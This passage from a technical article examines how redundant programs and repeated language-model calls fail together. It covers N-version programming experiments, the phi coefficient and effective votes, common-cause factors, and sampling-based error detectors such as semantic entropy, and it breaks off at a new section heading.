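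Littlewood and Miller also considered systems that fail only when every version fails. With five versions and three equally good methods, it is better to divide the versions among the methods two, two and one than three, one and one. The effect of mixing methods is less predictable under majority voting. According to Littlewood and colleagues, three versions from three different methods can sometimes do worse than three from a single method.

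### What a two-call comparison misses

Detection depends on how often two calls give the same wrong answer, because two wrong answers still raise an alarm if they differ. Suppose two calls are each wrong on 10% of invoices, the second is wrong in half the cases where the first is, and their answers match in 60% of the cases where both are wrong. Both are then wrong on 5% of invoices, with the same answer on 3% and different answers on 2%. The table compares this pair with one whose errors are independent but whose answers also match 60% of the time when both calls are wrong.

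| | Overlapping errors | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 85% | 81% |
| One right, one wrong | 10% | 18% |
| Both wrong, different answers | 2% | 0.4% |
| Both wrong, same answer | 3% | 0.6% |
| Invoices that raise an alarm | 12% | 18.4% |
| First call's errors that pass unseen | 30% | 6% |
| Agreed answers that are wrong | 3.4% | 0.7% |

The last row is the number of matching errors divided by all agreements, which is 3 out of 88 for the overlapping pair and 0.6 out of 81.6 for the independent one. The overlapping pair is still useful, because wrong payments fall from 10 to 3 in 100 invoices if a clerk resolves every alarm correctly. But when its two answers agree, they are almost five times as likely to be wrong as they would be if the errors were independent.

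The worse pair also raises fewer alarms, so a builder who picked the pair that agreed more often would get the one that misses more errors.

The share of errors that go undetected is the probability that the second call is wrong when the first is, multiplied by the probability that the two wrong answers then match. If these are 50% and 60%, 30% of errors go undetected. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers always match, so the share would be 50%. Even on a question with many possible answers, wrong answers can match often if one mistake is especially likely, such as returning the invoice total when the question asks for a different amount.

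*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) counts how often two models give the same wrong answer, among the questions that at least one of them gets wrong. For the overlapping pair this is 3 out of 15, or 20%. The paper then compares this count with a chance baseline, using other models' wrong answers to estimate how likely errors on each question are to match. The baseline matters because some questions have one especially likely wrong answer, which two unrelated models may both give. For catching errors, however, the uncorrected figure is the relevant one, because the comparator misses a shared wrong answer whatever its cause.

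### Phi and the effective number of votes

Researchers often summarise the overlap in errors with the phi coefficient. Mark each answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Phi is then the ordinary correlation between two replicas' marks:

φ = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1−p₁) p₂(1−p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the replicas' error rates and p₁₂ is the rate at which both are wrong. For the overlapping pair in the table, φ = (0.05 − 0.01)/0.09, or 0.44.

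Phi depends on the models' error rates as well as on how much their errors overlap. If one model is wrong on 5% of inputs and another on 20%, phi can't exceed 0.46, which it reaches when the weaker model is wrong every time the stronger one is. A moderate phi between unequal models can therefore mean that the weaker one never corrects the stronger. Phi also doesn't measure whether the wrong answers match.

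From phi we can calculate how many independent voters would carry as much information as a correlated panel. Let each of k replicas have the same error rate, and let v be the variance of its marks. For k independent replicas, the variance of the average mark is v/k. If every pair has correlation φ, the sum of the marks has variance kv + k(k−1)φv, and dividing by k² gives the variance of the average, v(1 + (k−1)φ)/k. This equals the variance for n independent replicas, v/n, if

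n = k / (1 + (k−1)φ).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies this formula, which comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish, to a panel of nine models. For a similar panel with k = 9 and φ = 0.4, the effective number of votes is 9/4.2, or about 2.1. At the same correlation, five replicas provide 1.9 effective votes, and a hundred provide less than 2.5. As k grows, the number approaches 1/φ but never exceeds it.

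The formula assumes that all pairs are about equally correlated. Three identical copies of one model and a fourth model with independent errors have an average φ of 0.5, so the formula gives 1.6 votes. In a majority vote, however, the copies always outvote the fourth model, which leaves one effective vote. A rule that counted the three copies as one replica would have two. Kohli checks the assumption with a second estimate, which divides k by the largest eigenvalue of the table of correlations. This eigenvalue measures how strongly the replicas vary together, and the estimate matches Kish's formula when all the correlations are equal.

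The effective number of votes also doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. In the example of easy and hard invoices, φ is the variance in difficulty divided by p(1−p), or 0.0225/0.09 = 0.25. Nine such replicas have 9/3 = 3 effective votes. The majority of three independent replicas would be wrong on 2.8% of invoices, but the majority of these nine is wrong on 6.2%. The rates differ because the formula matches the spread of the average mark, while the outcome of a vote depends on how often more than half the marks are wrong.

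### Failures with a common cause

Safety engineers for nuclear reactors and similar plants often use a simpler correction. They estimate a common-cause factor, the share of a channel's failures whose cause also makes the other channels fail. If each of two channels fails 1% of the time and a tenth of those failures are shared, both fail from the common cause 0.1% of the time. Each also fails independently 0.9% of the time, and these failures coincide 0.0081% of the time. In total, both channels fail together about 0.11% of the time, compared with 0.01% if all their failures were independent.

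Nearly all joint failures come from the common cause, so a third channel with the same shared failures would hardly help. It would remove almost all the coincidences between separate failures but leave the 0.1% from shared failures unchanged.

Littlewood cites a 1981 study by Bourne, Edwards and colleagues that reports factors between 0.07 and 0.4 where some data existed. They considered a system that works if at least two of its three channels work, and that is allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. If the channels failed independently, each could fail on 1.8% of demands and the system would still meet that limit. With realistic common causes, each could fail on only 0.5%.

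These figures come from hardware and can't simply be applied to language models. Littlewood also questions whether the common-cause factor stays constant as channels improve. If engineers mainly remove faults that affect only one channel, shared faults will make up a growing share of those that remain. In the example above, halving the separate failures without changing the shared ones would reduce each channel's failure rate from 1% to 0.55% and raise the common-cause factor from 0.10 to 0.18, but the rate of joint failures would barely change.

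### Why pairs do not determine the all-wrong rate

For a larger panel, it matters how often every replica is wrong at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, shows that pairwise figures cannot settle this. Chen's example has three models, each wrong half the time, with independent errors in every pair. Here are two ways in which that can happen, each with four equally common kinds of query:

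| Share of queries | Models that are wrong, case 1 | Models that are wrong, case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | none | X |
| 25% | X and Y | Y |
| 25% | X and Z | Z |
| 25% | Y and Z | X, Y and Z |

In both cases each model is wrong on half the queries and each pair is wrong together on a quarter, as independence requires. Phi is therefore zero for every pair, and the formula gives three effective votes. Pairwise measurements cannot distinguish the cases, even though the three models are never all wrong on the same query in case 1 and are all wrong on a quarter of queries in case 2.

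Majority voting does much worse in case 1, even though case 1 has the lower all-wrong rate. A majority of the models are wrong on 75% of queries in case 1, compared with 25% in case 2. A low all-wrong rate means that at least one model is usually right, but the majority can still be wrong.

The same thing happens with more realistic error rates. Pool A is the earlier pool of models, for which a tenth of invoices are hard. In Pool B, every model is wrong on the same 2.7% of invoices, and on the rest each model is wrong independently 7.5% of the time. In both pools, a single model is wrong on 10% of invoices, both models in a pair are wrong on 3.25%, and φ is 0.25. But with nine replicas, all nine are wrong on only 0.05% of invoices in Pool A, compared with 2.7% in Pool B. The majority is wrong on 6.2% in Pool A and 2.7% in Pool B.

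Extrapolating from pairs is most dangerous for panels like Pool B. Adding replicas can't push its all-wrong rate below 2.7%, because all replicas fail on some of the same invoices. Chen proves that if a standard statistical model, in which shared difficulty varies smoothly along a bell curve, is fitted to the pairwise figures, it predicts a rate that falls towards zero as the panel grows.

The remedy is to count the queries that every member of the panel gets wrong, using a test set with known answers. If these failures are rare, measuring their rate takes many queries. When a panel has no such failures in 100 queries, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence). Ruling out a rate above 0.1% at the same confidence takes about 3,000 queries without one.

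### The ceiling, and how to get round it

A rule that must return one of the replicas' answers is wrong whenever all the replicas are wrong, so its accuracy can't exceed one minus the all-wrong rate. This limit applies to majority voting, weighted voting and routers, which are programs that choose which model should handle each query. A selector that picked a correct answer whenever one existed would reach the limit exactly.

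The ceiling also means that any such rule can improve on the best single model's accuracy by at most that model's error rate minus the all-wrong rate. If the best model is wrong on 10% of queries and all the models are wrong together on 4%, perfect selection would add six percentage points. Chen, who measured these quantities for 67 models, notes that a low all-wrong rate shows only that improvement is possible. A real rule still has to identify which replica is right.

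The limit doesn't apply to a rule that can construct a new answer. Suppose three replicas report the total, the deposit and the amount to pay on the chair invoice:

- One reads the deposit as 300.00 and returns 1,080.00.
- Another reads the total as 1,330.00 and returns 930.00.
- The last reads both figures correctly but subtracts badly and returns 880.00.

All three amounts are wrong. But two replicas have the right total and two have the right deposit, so a program that votes on each figure and does the subtraction itself gets 980.00. Lyons and Vanderkulk got the same benefit by voting after each module instead of once at the end.

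A rule that abstains can't supply the missing right answer either, but it can avoid returning a wrong one. In the two-call example, both calls are wrong on 5% of invoices, so any rule that always returns one of their answers pays at least 5% of invoices incorrectly. A program that pays only when the calls agree pays 3% incorrectly. On the other 2%, the two wrong answers differ, so the program doesn't pay. The error rate of such a program can't fall below the rate at which all the replicas return the *same* wrong answer.

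If the program pays only when every replica agrees, adding a replica can't increase the number of wrong payments, because the new replica can turn an agreement into a disagreement but never the reverse. Adding replicas to a majority vote may increase that number.

Adding replicas also raises more alarms. In Pool A, nine replicas all return the right amount on only 57% of invoices, so the program would stop on about 43% of them. In Pool B, if the replicas all return the same wrong amount whenever every model gets an invoice wrong, the program with nine replicas would stop on just under half of its invoices and still make nearly all of the wrong payments it would make with three.

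## Experiments with several programs written from one specification

Researchers have to measure how often real replicas fail together, and this is easiest when the replicas are programs. A program normally returns the same output for the same input, a computer can run it on a million inputs, and the comparator only has to check whether the outputs are identical. Early supporters of N-version programming assumed that separately written programs would rarely fail on the same input, and several research groups have since tested this assumption.

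### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson checked the programs' outputs against an answer key in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They point out that two earlier experiments had no answer key and treated an output as correct whenever both versions produced it, so those experiments would have accepted a shared wrong answer.

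Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. The program, part of an imaginary missile-defence system, receives up to 100 radar points, checks fifteen conditions, most of them geometric, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. One check, for example, is whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The program returns 241 true-or-false values, and Knight and Leveson counted a failure if any of them differed from the output of a carefully tested reference program.

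Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Each got a different set of tests, because a shared set might have removed the same fault from all of them. Then all 27 programs ran on the same million random inputs. Each input represented an unusual radar event. If one such event happened every ten minutes, a million would take about twenty years.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, and the worst failed 9,656 times. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 inputs with two or more failures. The observed count was about 100 standard deviations higher.

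Programs written at different universities also failed together. One Irvine program failed on 97 inputs, and one Virginia program failed on 94 of the same inputs. If their failures had been independent, even one shared failure would have been unlikely. Phi for this pair is only 0.20 because the Virginia program failed 2,297 times in all, but it would almost never have corrected the Irvine program.

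### Different mistakes, same inputs

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and roughly half of them involved more than one program. Some of the faults found in only one program were crude. One programmer had typed the wrong index into a list of coordinates, which caused 1,297 failures, but the 200 acceptance tests had not revealed the mistake.

The shared faults were subtler. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. One program with this fault failed on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the 231. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent, but they can give different results when a computer compares only six significant digits. This fault made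 each of the four programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times.

So a shared fault need not cause many shared failures, and programs can also fail together because of different faults. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, found apparently different logical errors that made programs fail on the same inputs. They attribute this to special cases that are difficult for several parts of the solution at once. For instance, three points that almost coincide might cause errors in one program's calculation of an angle and another's calculation of a circle. An engineer who read the two programs and saw no common mistake could easily conclude that they would fail independently. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson's analysis thus traces the uneven difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's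 model to particular lines of code.

Algirdas Avižienis, who had helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students severely criticized the experiment, arguing that a more disciplined development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they could find no statistical test of independence in the critics' own experiments. Meanwhile, a NASA-led team that included one of the critics had collected the same kind of data from 20 programs, developed by a method close to the one the critics preferred. The team had also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

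Knight and Leveson also disagreed with a critic about what counts as a failure. The critic held that a voting system gives a wrong result only if the wrong outputs match. Knight and Leveson replied that the purpose of masking errors is to keep a service running, so a system that can't produce an answer has failed too. For the invoice program, which can stop and ask a clerk, matching wrong answers are what matter. For the missile programs, the choice of definition made no difference, because each value is either true or false, so two wrong values always match. When the experimenters repeated the vote separately for each value, they got the same results.

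### Voting without independence

In 1997 the software researcher Les Hatton argued that voting can be worthwhile even if failures are correlated. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) summarises his claim that three programs of ordinary quality with a majority vote will be more reliable than one program that has received all the effort. The data from 1986 give him some support. An average single program failed on 0.070% of inputs and an average trio on 0.0037%, which is 19 times less often. This is a large improvement, although the trio would have failed over 600 times less often than a single program if the failures had been independent.

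Much of this gain came from outvoting one bad program. When Littlewood and colleagues removed the worst program from the pool, the average failure rate of single programs halved, but the trios' rate fell by only about 14%, so the factor dropped from 19 to 11. It dropped to 7 when they removed the worst four, then rose unevenly as they removed more, reaching 92 at one point.

Hatton's argument holds only if the factor by which voting reduces failures grows, or at least doesn't shrink, as programs improve. In another experiment with 20 programs, it tended to shrink. Voting reduced failures 64-fold under simulated sensor conditions in which a single program failed on 0.64% of inputs, but only halved them under conditions in which it failed on 0.0038%. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that nobody can say in advance which way the factor will move, so diversity isn't always the better use of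 money. In a later review, they see clear evidence that design diversity increases reliability somewhat, but no agreement about how much.

### Coding agents in place of students

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents, which are programs that use a model to write, run and correct code. They combined 23 models, across five agent systems, with three programming languages (Pascal, Python and Rust). Each of the 69 combinations received the original specification and 15 worked examples, and had one attempt. Twelve produced no usable program, five produced programs that crashed, and four produced programs that gave wrong answers. The other 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

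These 48 programs then ran on a million random inputs. Twenty-seven never failed, a much larger share than among the students' programs. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 115 inputs. They did so on 429, which is 29 standard deviations more than expected.

The agent programs failed 387 times on average, and the 17,296 possible voting trios failed 131 times on average. Ron and colleagues present the drop as strong evidence that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. The averages hide a very uneven distribution, though. The averages, percentiles and pair counts they publish fit the following breakdown:

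| Number of programs | Failures of each | Failures in total |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 16 | 419 | 6,704 |
| 1 | 435 | 435 |
| 1 | 969 | 969 |
| 1 | 10,469 | 10,469 |

One program accounts for 56% of all the failures. In any trio, the other two programs outvote its own mistakes. Without that program, a single program would average 173 failures and a trio 123, so voting would remove 29% of failures instead of 66%.

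Almost all the failures that remain after voting occur on the same 419 inputs. The sixteen programs in the table's third row and the two worst programs all fail on these inputs. About 31% of trios contain at least two of these eighteen programs, and every such trio fails on all 419. No trio fails on more than 419 inputs, because voting removes failures unique to one program but not those that programs share.

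Programs picked at random from this pool are considerably better at detecting the shared fault than at masking it. A single program has the fault 37.5% of the time, and a trio that takes a majority vote outputs the fault's wrong answers 31% of the time. If a builder instead runs two programs and raises an alarm when they differ, the fault goes unnoticed only if both have it, which is true of 14% of pairs. With three programs and an alarm at any difference, the figure is 5%.

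Changing the programming language did not help much. The 419 shared failures occur among the programs in each language, whether Pascal, Python or Rust. Changing the agent system did not remove the overlap either. Of 158 pairs in which programs from different agent systems both failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. However, none of the eleven admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex agent failed. A builder who knew that could have used any one of them without a vote, but it would be hard to find out without a reference program.

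Ordinary testing would probably not have exposed the shared fault either. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests, and it takes about 7,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

### The circle through three points

The 419 failures come from conditions 9 and 14, which both depend on whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many of the faulty programs calculate the circle that passes through all three points. They should calculate the smallest circle that contains the points, which is not always the same circle.

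The points A (0, 0), B (8, 0) and C (4, 2) form an obtuse triangle, with an angle larger than 90 degrees at C. The circle through all three points has its centre at (4, −3) and a radius of 5. But a smaller circle, centred halfway between A and B at (4, 0) with a radius of 4, passes through A and B and contains C, which is 2 from its centre. If the radius in the condition is 4.5, the points therefore fit inside a circle of that size. A program that uses the circle through all three points compares 5 with 4.5 and wrongly reports that they don't fit.

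In a triangle with no obtuse angle the two circles coincide, so the program is right. With an obtuse triangle it fails only when the given radius is at least that of the smaller circle but less than that of the larger. This makes the fault rare on random inputs and hard to spot in testing. The formula is also a natural choice, since school geometry teaches that three points determine a circle. A later section discusses what in their training leads models from different companies to choose it so often.

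The test of independence shows beyond doubt that these programs fail together, with a result 29 standard deviations from chance. But the result is less general than it looks, because it mostly reflects one mistaken idea about geometry, counted once for each input that triggers it.

### Faults in the specification

Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Difficulty and ambiguity have different remedies. The circle condition clearly requires programs to check whether the points can lie within or on a circle of the given radius. A programmer who calculates the wrong circle has misunderstood the geometry, and another program or a better test might catch the error. But if a sentence in the specification has two defensible readings, a vote between programs can't show which one the customer meant.

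Conditions 3 and 10 are ambiguous. They test whether an angle is smaller than π − ε or larger than π + ε, where ε is a parameter and angles are in radians. The angle between two lines can be measured from either side, as θ or as 2π − θ, and in exact arithmetic both give the same result. But the specification also requires comparisons to use only six significant digits. If θ is 0.499996 and π − ε is 0.5, the two numbers differ at six digits, so the condition is true. Measured from the other side, the angle is 5.783189 and the threshold π + ε is 5.783185. Both round to 5.78319, so the condition is false.

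Programs written with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were marked as failing whenever they measured the angle from the other side, although the original specification allows either way of measuring. Arguably, the reference program and the Gemini programs were all correct and the specification was at fault. Such cases are a tiny fraction of the failures in this experiment, but real specifications are rarely prepared as carefully. Knight and Leveson's specification had already been used in an earlier experiment that exposed its worst ambiguities, and they were confident that it did not cause the common faults they described.

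One could test the specification's influence by giving different programmers independently written versions of it. Knight and Leveson mention an experiment with three versions in different specification languages, but one person wrote all three, so they could all have contained the same misconception. According to Shape of Code, people often suspect that a common specification causes common mistakes, but there is no known published study that measures the effect.

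### Many problems and twelve models

One missile program can't show how often generated programs share faults in general. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* covers 224 programming-contest problems. For each problem, twelve models wrote five solutions for every combination of five languages and three kinds of prompt, making 900 attempts. The study discarded the 41% that failed three basic tests and compared the rest on about 30 further tests per problem, two thirds of them edge cases such as the largest allowed inputs.

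Majority voting raised average reliability from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. The study also calculates the gain voting would have achieved if each program had kept its own failure rate but failed on tests at random. Groups of three achieved 43% of that gain and groups of five achieved 44%. When all the programs came from the same model, the figures were only 27% for three and 24% for five. Using different languages helped a little, and rewording the prompt made hardly any difference.

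The absolute levels should be read with some caution. About 68% of the programs that survived the basic tests were fully correct, which is hard to reconcile with an average reliability of 0.88 unless the difference comes from averaging by problem. Independence is also a strict standard for the models, since uneven difficulty alone makes failures overlap. The study separated edge cases from ordinary inputs, but this only partly corrects for the overlap.

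Still, the overlap in failures was large. Among programs that failed at least one test, the average pair failed together more often than chance predicts, by 2.04 standard deviations on ordinary inputs. This score equals phi times the square root of one less than the number of tests, so with ten tests it corresponds to a phi of about 0.7. The score rose to 3.39 on edge cases, partly because there were more edge-case tests. Two thirds of pairs deviated significantly from independence on ordinary inputs, and 72% did on edge cases.

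The choice of models to combine matters considerably. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least correlated failures, and trios drawn from them achieved 59% of the gain that independent failures would have given. Still, no combination beat the best single model. The strongest pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1 mini, reached a reliability of 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. This agrees with the missile experiment, in which one vendor's programs needed no vote. Both results depend on having an answer key that identifies the best model, and the study did not test any models of the largest class.

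The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs from fifteen of the problems. On one problem, 34 programs produced 16 different patterns of failed tests, but most had the same flaw. They tried to decide how values on a grid were connected by using totals such as the grid's dimensions, without looking at where the values were. A count of joint failures on a small test set can miss a shared flaw like this. Brilliant and colleagues had found the reverse, with different mistakes causing the same failures. On other problems, many programs failed identically because they used the same slow method and ran out of time on large inputs.

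### Other ways to use generated programs

Another experiment from 2026 pooled model-written programs with human-written ones from earlier research, for three specifications with exhaustive tests. The researchers counted a pair as failing only when both programs failed. This standard is less strict than majority voting and suits a protection system that either program can trigger alone, such as an emergency shutdown. Pairing model-written programs improved reliability, especially when the two came from different sources, but the benefit depended partly on the language and the generation settings.

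Galápagos, which Ron, Baudry and Monperrus built with two colleagues, starts from an existing program and has a model write variants that behave the same way. The variants can protect against a faulty compiler, the software that translates source code into machine instructions, because a compiler may mistranslate one variant and handle another correctly. They don't protect against errors in the original program, such as calculating the wrong circle, because every faithful variant repeats them.

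Generated programs can also show how reliable a model is on a task that has no answer key. Valentin and colleagues (2025) propose a measure called incoherence, which Ron and colleagues cite as a stand-in for error that needs no reference program. It measures how often two programs generated for the same task give different outputs. Whenever they differ, at least one is wrong, so the average error rate must be at least half the rate of disagreement. The overlapping pair of invoice calls in the previous section raised alarms on 12% of invoices, so their average error rate had to be at least 6%. It was actually 10%, and the other four points came from invoices on which both calls were wrong.

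If a task has only one correct output, a high incoherence score is firm evidence that at least one program is wrong. A low score is weak evidence that the programs are right, because a model may make the same mistake in both.

### Compilers as a counterexample

Separately written programs do not always share faults. A research group that tests C compilers generated random programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. In nearly three years, the group reported about 300 bugs and never saw two independent compilers produce the same wrong result.

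The group's explanation is that most of these bugs are deep in the optimiser, the part of a compiler that rearranges a program to make it faster. Each compiler's optimiser uses its own internal representation of the program, so its developers solve problems that other teams don't have. The missile programs, by contrast, are short, and their difficult parts come straight from the specification, which every author has to interpret.

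The group had no answer key, so its comparison could not have detected a mistake that every compiler made. It also did not test some obscure parts of the C language, where compiler writers are most likely to misread the standard in the same way. The group had earlier found that every compiler it tried sometimes mishandled one of these features, but it did not check whether the errors coincided.

For model calls, the distinction suggests that comparing replicas will detect faults in their internal workings more reliably than faults of interpretation. Two providers' servers are unlikely to corrupt the same digit of an invoice, but two models may well both take "amount to pay" to mean the total.

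### Exact answers and narrow tasks

Experiments with programs can measure very small failure rates. The circle fault affects about one input in 2,400, and an ordinary benchmark of a few hundred questions would probably have missed it. A reference program also lets researchers count shared wrong answers directly, if the reference is correct. Knight and Leveson accepted that all 27 programs and the reference might share a fault, and noted that such a fault would only have strengthened their conclusion.

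These experiments give precise results, but only for a narrow kind of task. The 1986 experiment and its repetition both use one specification, and their failure rates depend on how the random inputs are generated. A different distribution of radar points would contain more or fewer obtuse triangles of the size that triggers failures. Contest problems cover a wider range of tasks, but each input still has one exact output. To count failures in open-ended answers, a researcher would first need a way to compare their meaning.

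A program also keeps its author's mistakes from one run to the next, whereas a model reads each invoice afresh. Ron and colleagues took one program from each combination and did not measure how much a second attempt by the same agent would differ.

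## Experiments that repeat a call to the same model

Researchers first repeated calls to one model to raise its accuracy by voting, and later to detect errors through disagreement.

### Voting and SelfCheckGPT

Xuezhi Wang and colleagues proposed self-consistency in 2022. In this method, a program asks a model to reason in writing before answering, samples many solutions, and returns the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. Voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's model PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

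The right answer can win with less than half of the votes. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time. If seven wrong answers each come up 10% of the time, a vote over 64 samples is right about 98% of the time. If a single wrong answer comes up 50% of the time instead, the vote is right only about 3% of the time. Voting favours the model's most likely answer, whether or not it is right. Voting probably works well on school mathematics because different arithmetic slips lead to different wrong numbers.

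SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) compares samples of longer texts. As *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) describes it, the program generates a main reply at temperature 0 and several more at temperature 1. It then checks each sentence of the main reply against the other replies. Suppose a model writes a short history of the chair supplier and makes up its founding year. If the other replies give different years, the sentence with the made-up year gets a high score. The program flags a sentence when its score passes a threshold chosen on examples with known answers.

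### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, gives one score for how widely a model's replies differ in meaning. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) sets out the calculation in three steps:

1. Sample several replies to the same question.
2. Put replies that mean the same into one group. A language model checks whether each of two replies follows from the other, and they share a group only if both do.
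3. Compute the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of how evenly the replies spread over them.

If pₖ is the share of replies in group k, the formula in *HalluScan* (2026) is

H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ.

Suppose the program asks ten times for a sentence stating what the company owes for the chairs. Six replies give 980.00 in various wordings, three give 1,380.00, and one gives 1,780.00 after adding the deposit instead of subtracting it. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90, on a scale from 0, when all ten replies mean the same thing, to 2.30, when they all mean different things. The builder picks a threshold and treats any question with entropy above it as a possible error.

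The entropy would also be 0.90 if six replies were 1,380.00 and three were 980.00, because the formula doesn't depend on which group is right. If all ten were 1,380.00, the entropy would be 0, the same as for ten right answers.

The grouping can also be wrong. "The company owes 980.00 after its deposit" implies "The company owes 980.00", but the second doesn't imply the first. A strict checker would count two meanings and raise the entropy, even though both answers give the same amount.

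Researchers usually report the quality of such a detector as its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A detector that scores at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that ranks every wrong answer above every right one has an AUROC of 1.

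Results for semantic entropy vary widely between tests. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026), semantic entropy reaches about 0.82 for a small Llama model on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. On the benchmark in *BEACON* (2026), it reaches only 0.60, and the best variant of SelfCheckGPT reaches 0.58. The results may differ partly because some sets of errors contain more wrong answers that the model repeats in every sample.

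### Errors that come back in every sample

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) separated errors that a model repeats from the rest. They asked models questions from TriviaQA and from SciQ, a set of science questions, and recorded each model's answer at temperature 0. For every wrong answer, they drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 samples meant the same as the original answer, and inconsistent otherwise.

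They then tested semantic entropy with ten samples per question on four models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 when all the wrong answers in the test were inconsistent errors. When all of them were self-consistent errors, it was between 0.36 and 0.54, no better than chance.

The poor result follows partly from how Tan and colleagues defined these errors. They chose errors on which 15 samples agreed, so ten more samples at the same temperature will nearly always agree too. This also explains how a detector can do worse than chance. If every self-consistent error and 80% of the right answers had an entropy of zero, the detector would rank the other 20% of right answers as more suspicious than any of the errors, and the AUROC would be 0.4.

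Detectors that don't compare samples also did worse on self-consistent errors, though the definition of these errors explains that result less easily. One method asks the model whether its own answer is true and uses the probability of "true" as a score. Its AUROC was 0.67 to 0.85 on inconsistent errors but 0.53 to 0.75 on self-consistent ones. Tan and colleagues also trained small networks, called probes, to recognise wrong answers from the model's internal activations. The AUROC of probes trained on one set of questions and tested on the other fell from 0.86–0.92 to 0.69–0.79.

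The number of self-consistent errors matters more to a builder. Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Suppose a small model gets 30 questions in 100 wrong and a large one gets 12 wrong, and each makes 5 self-consistent errors. The large model is still better, but repeated calls would miss 42% of its errors, compared with 17% of the small model's.

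The counts depend on the number of samples and the temperature, however. An answer that comes up 95% of the time has a 46% chance of appearing in all 15 samples, so some of these errors would probably have varied over more samples. A low temperature also makes repetition more likely. *HACK* (2025) found wrong answers with little or no variation at a temperature of 1, and more of them at 0.5.

A test on law-school admission questions shows the same pattern in stronger models. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5 got 75 of 77 questions right on its first attempt, and a vote over five samples corrected neither of its two errors. Voting didn't help Gemini 2.5 Pro or DeepSeek-R1 either. A much smaller model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, gave five identical answers on only 22% of the questions, and voting raised its accuracy from 52% to 56%. With so few errors, the 77 questions are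 weak evidence on their own. But on another 1,037 questions, voting corrected only 18 of GPT-5's first answers.

### Reading an answer with a second model

Tan and colleagues also checked whether a different model repeats these errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

This is encouraging, but 9.6% understates the chance that a comparison of the two models misses the error. An error counted only if Llama returned the same wrong answer in every sample. If Llama returned that answer half the time, the error wasn't counted, but a single call would still have missed it half the time. Llama3.1-70B is also the larger model and may simply have known more of the answers.

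Based on this finding, Tan and colleagues built a cross-model probe. It works as follows:

1. The first model answers the question.
2. A second model, the verifier, reads the question and the answer but doesn't write anything.
3. A small network trained on marked examples turns the verifier's internal activations into an error score.
4. The program combines this score with one from a probe on the first model, giving each a weight chosen on separate examples.

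The verifier reads the text in a single pass, which takes much less compute than generating ten or more samples. On self-consistent errors from a question set the probes had not trained on, the AUROC rose by 0.05 to 0.10, to between 0.79 and 0.88.

Much of this gain may come from the verifier's size. For self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, using a larger verifier helped more than using one from another family. The ordinary probe scored 0.825. Adding a 3-billion-parameter verifier raised this to 0.836 if it came from the same family and 0.845 if it was a Llama model. With verifiers of about 70 billion parameters, the scores were 0.869 and 0.879, respectively.

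The method needs labelled answers for training. It also needs the model's internal activations, which companies that sell access to their models rarely provide. A builder could still run an open verifier on a closed model's answers. In the SciQ test, the large Llama verifier scored 0.874 without any information from inside the first model.

### High agreement on hard questions

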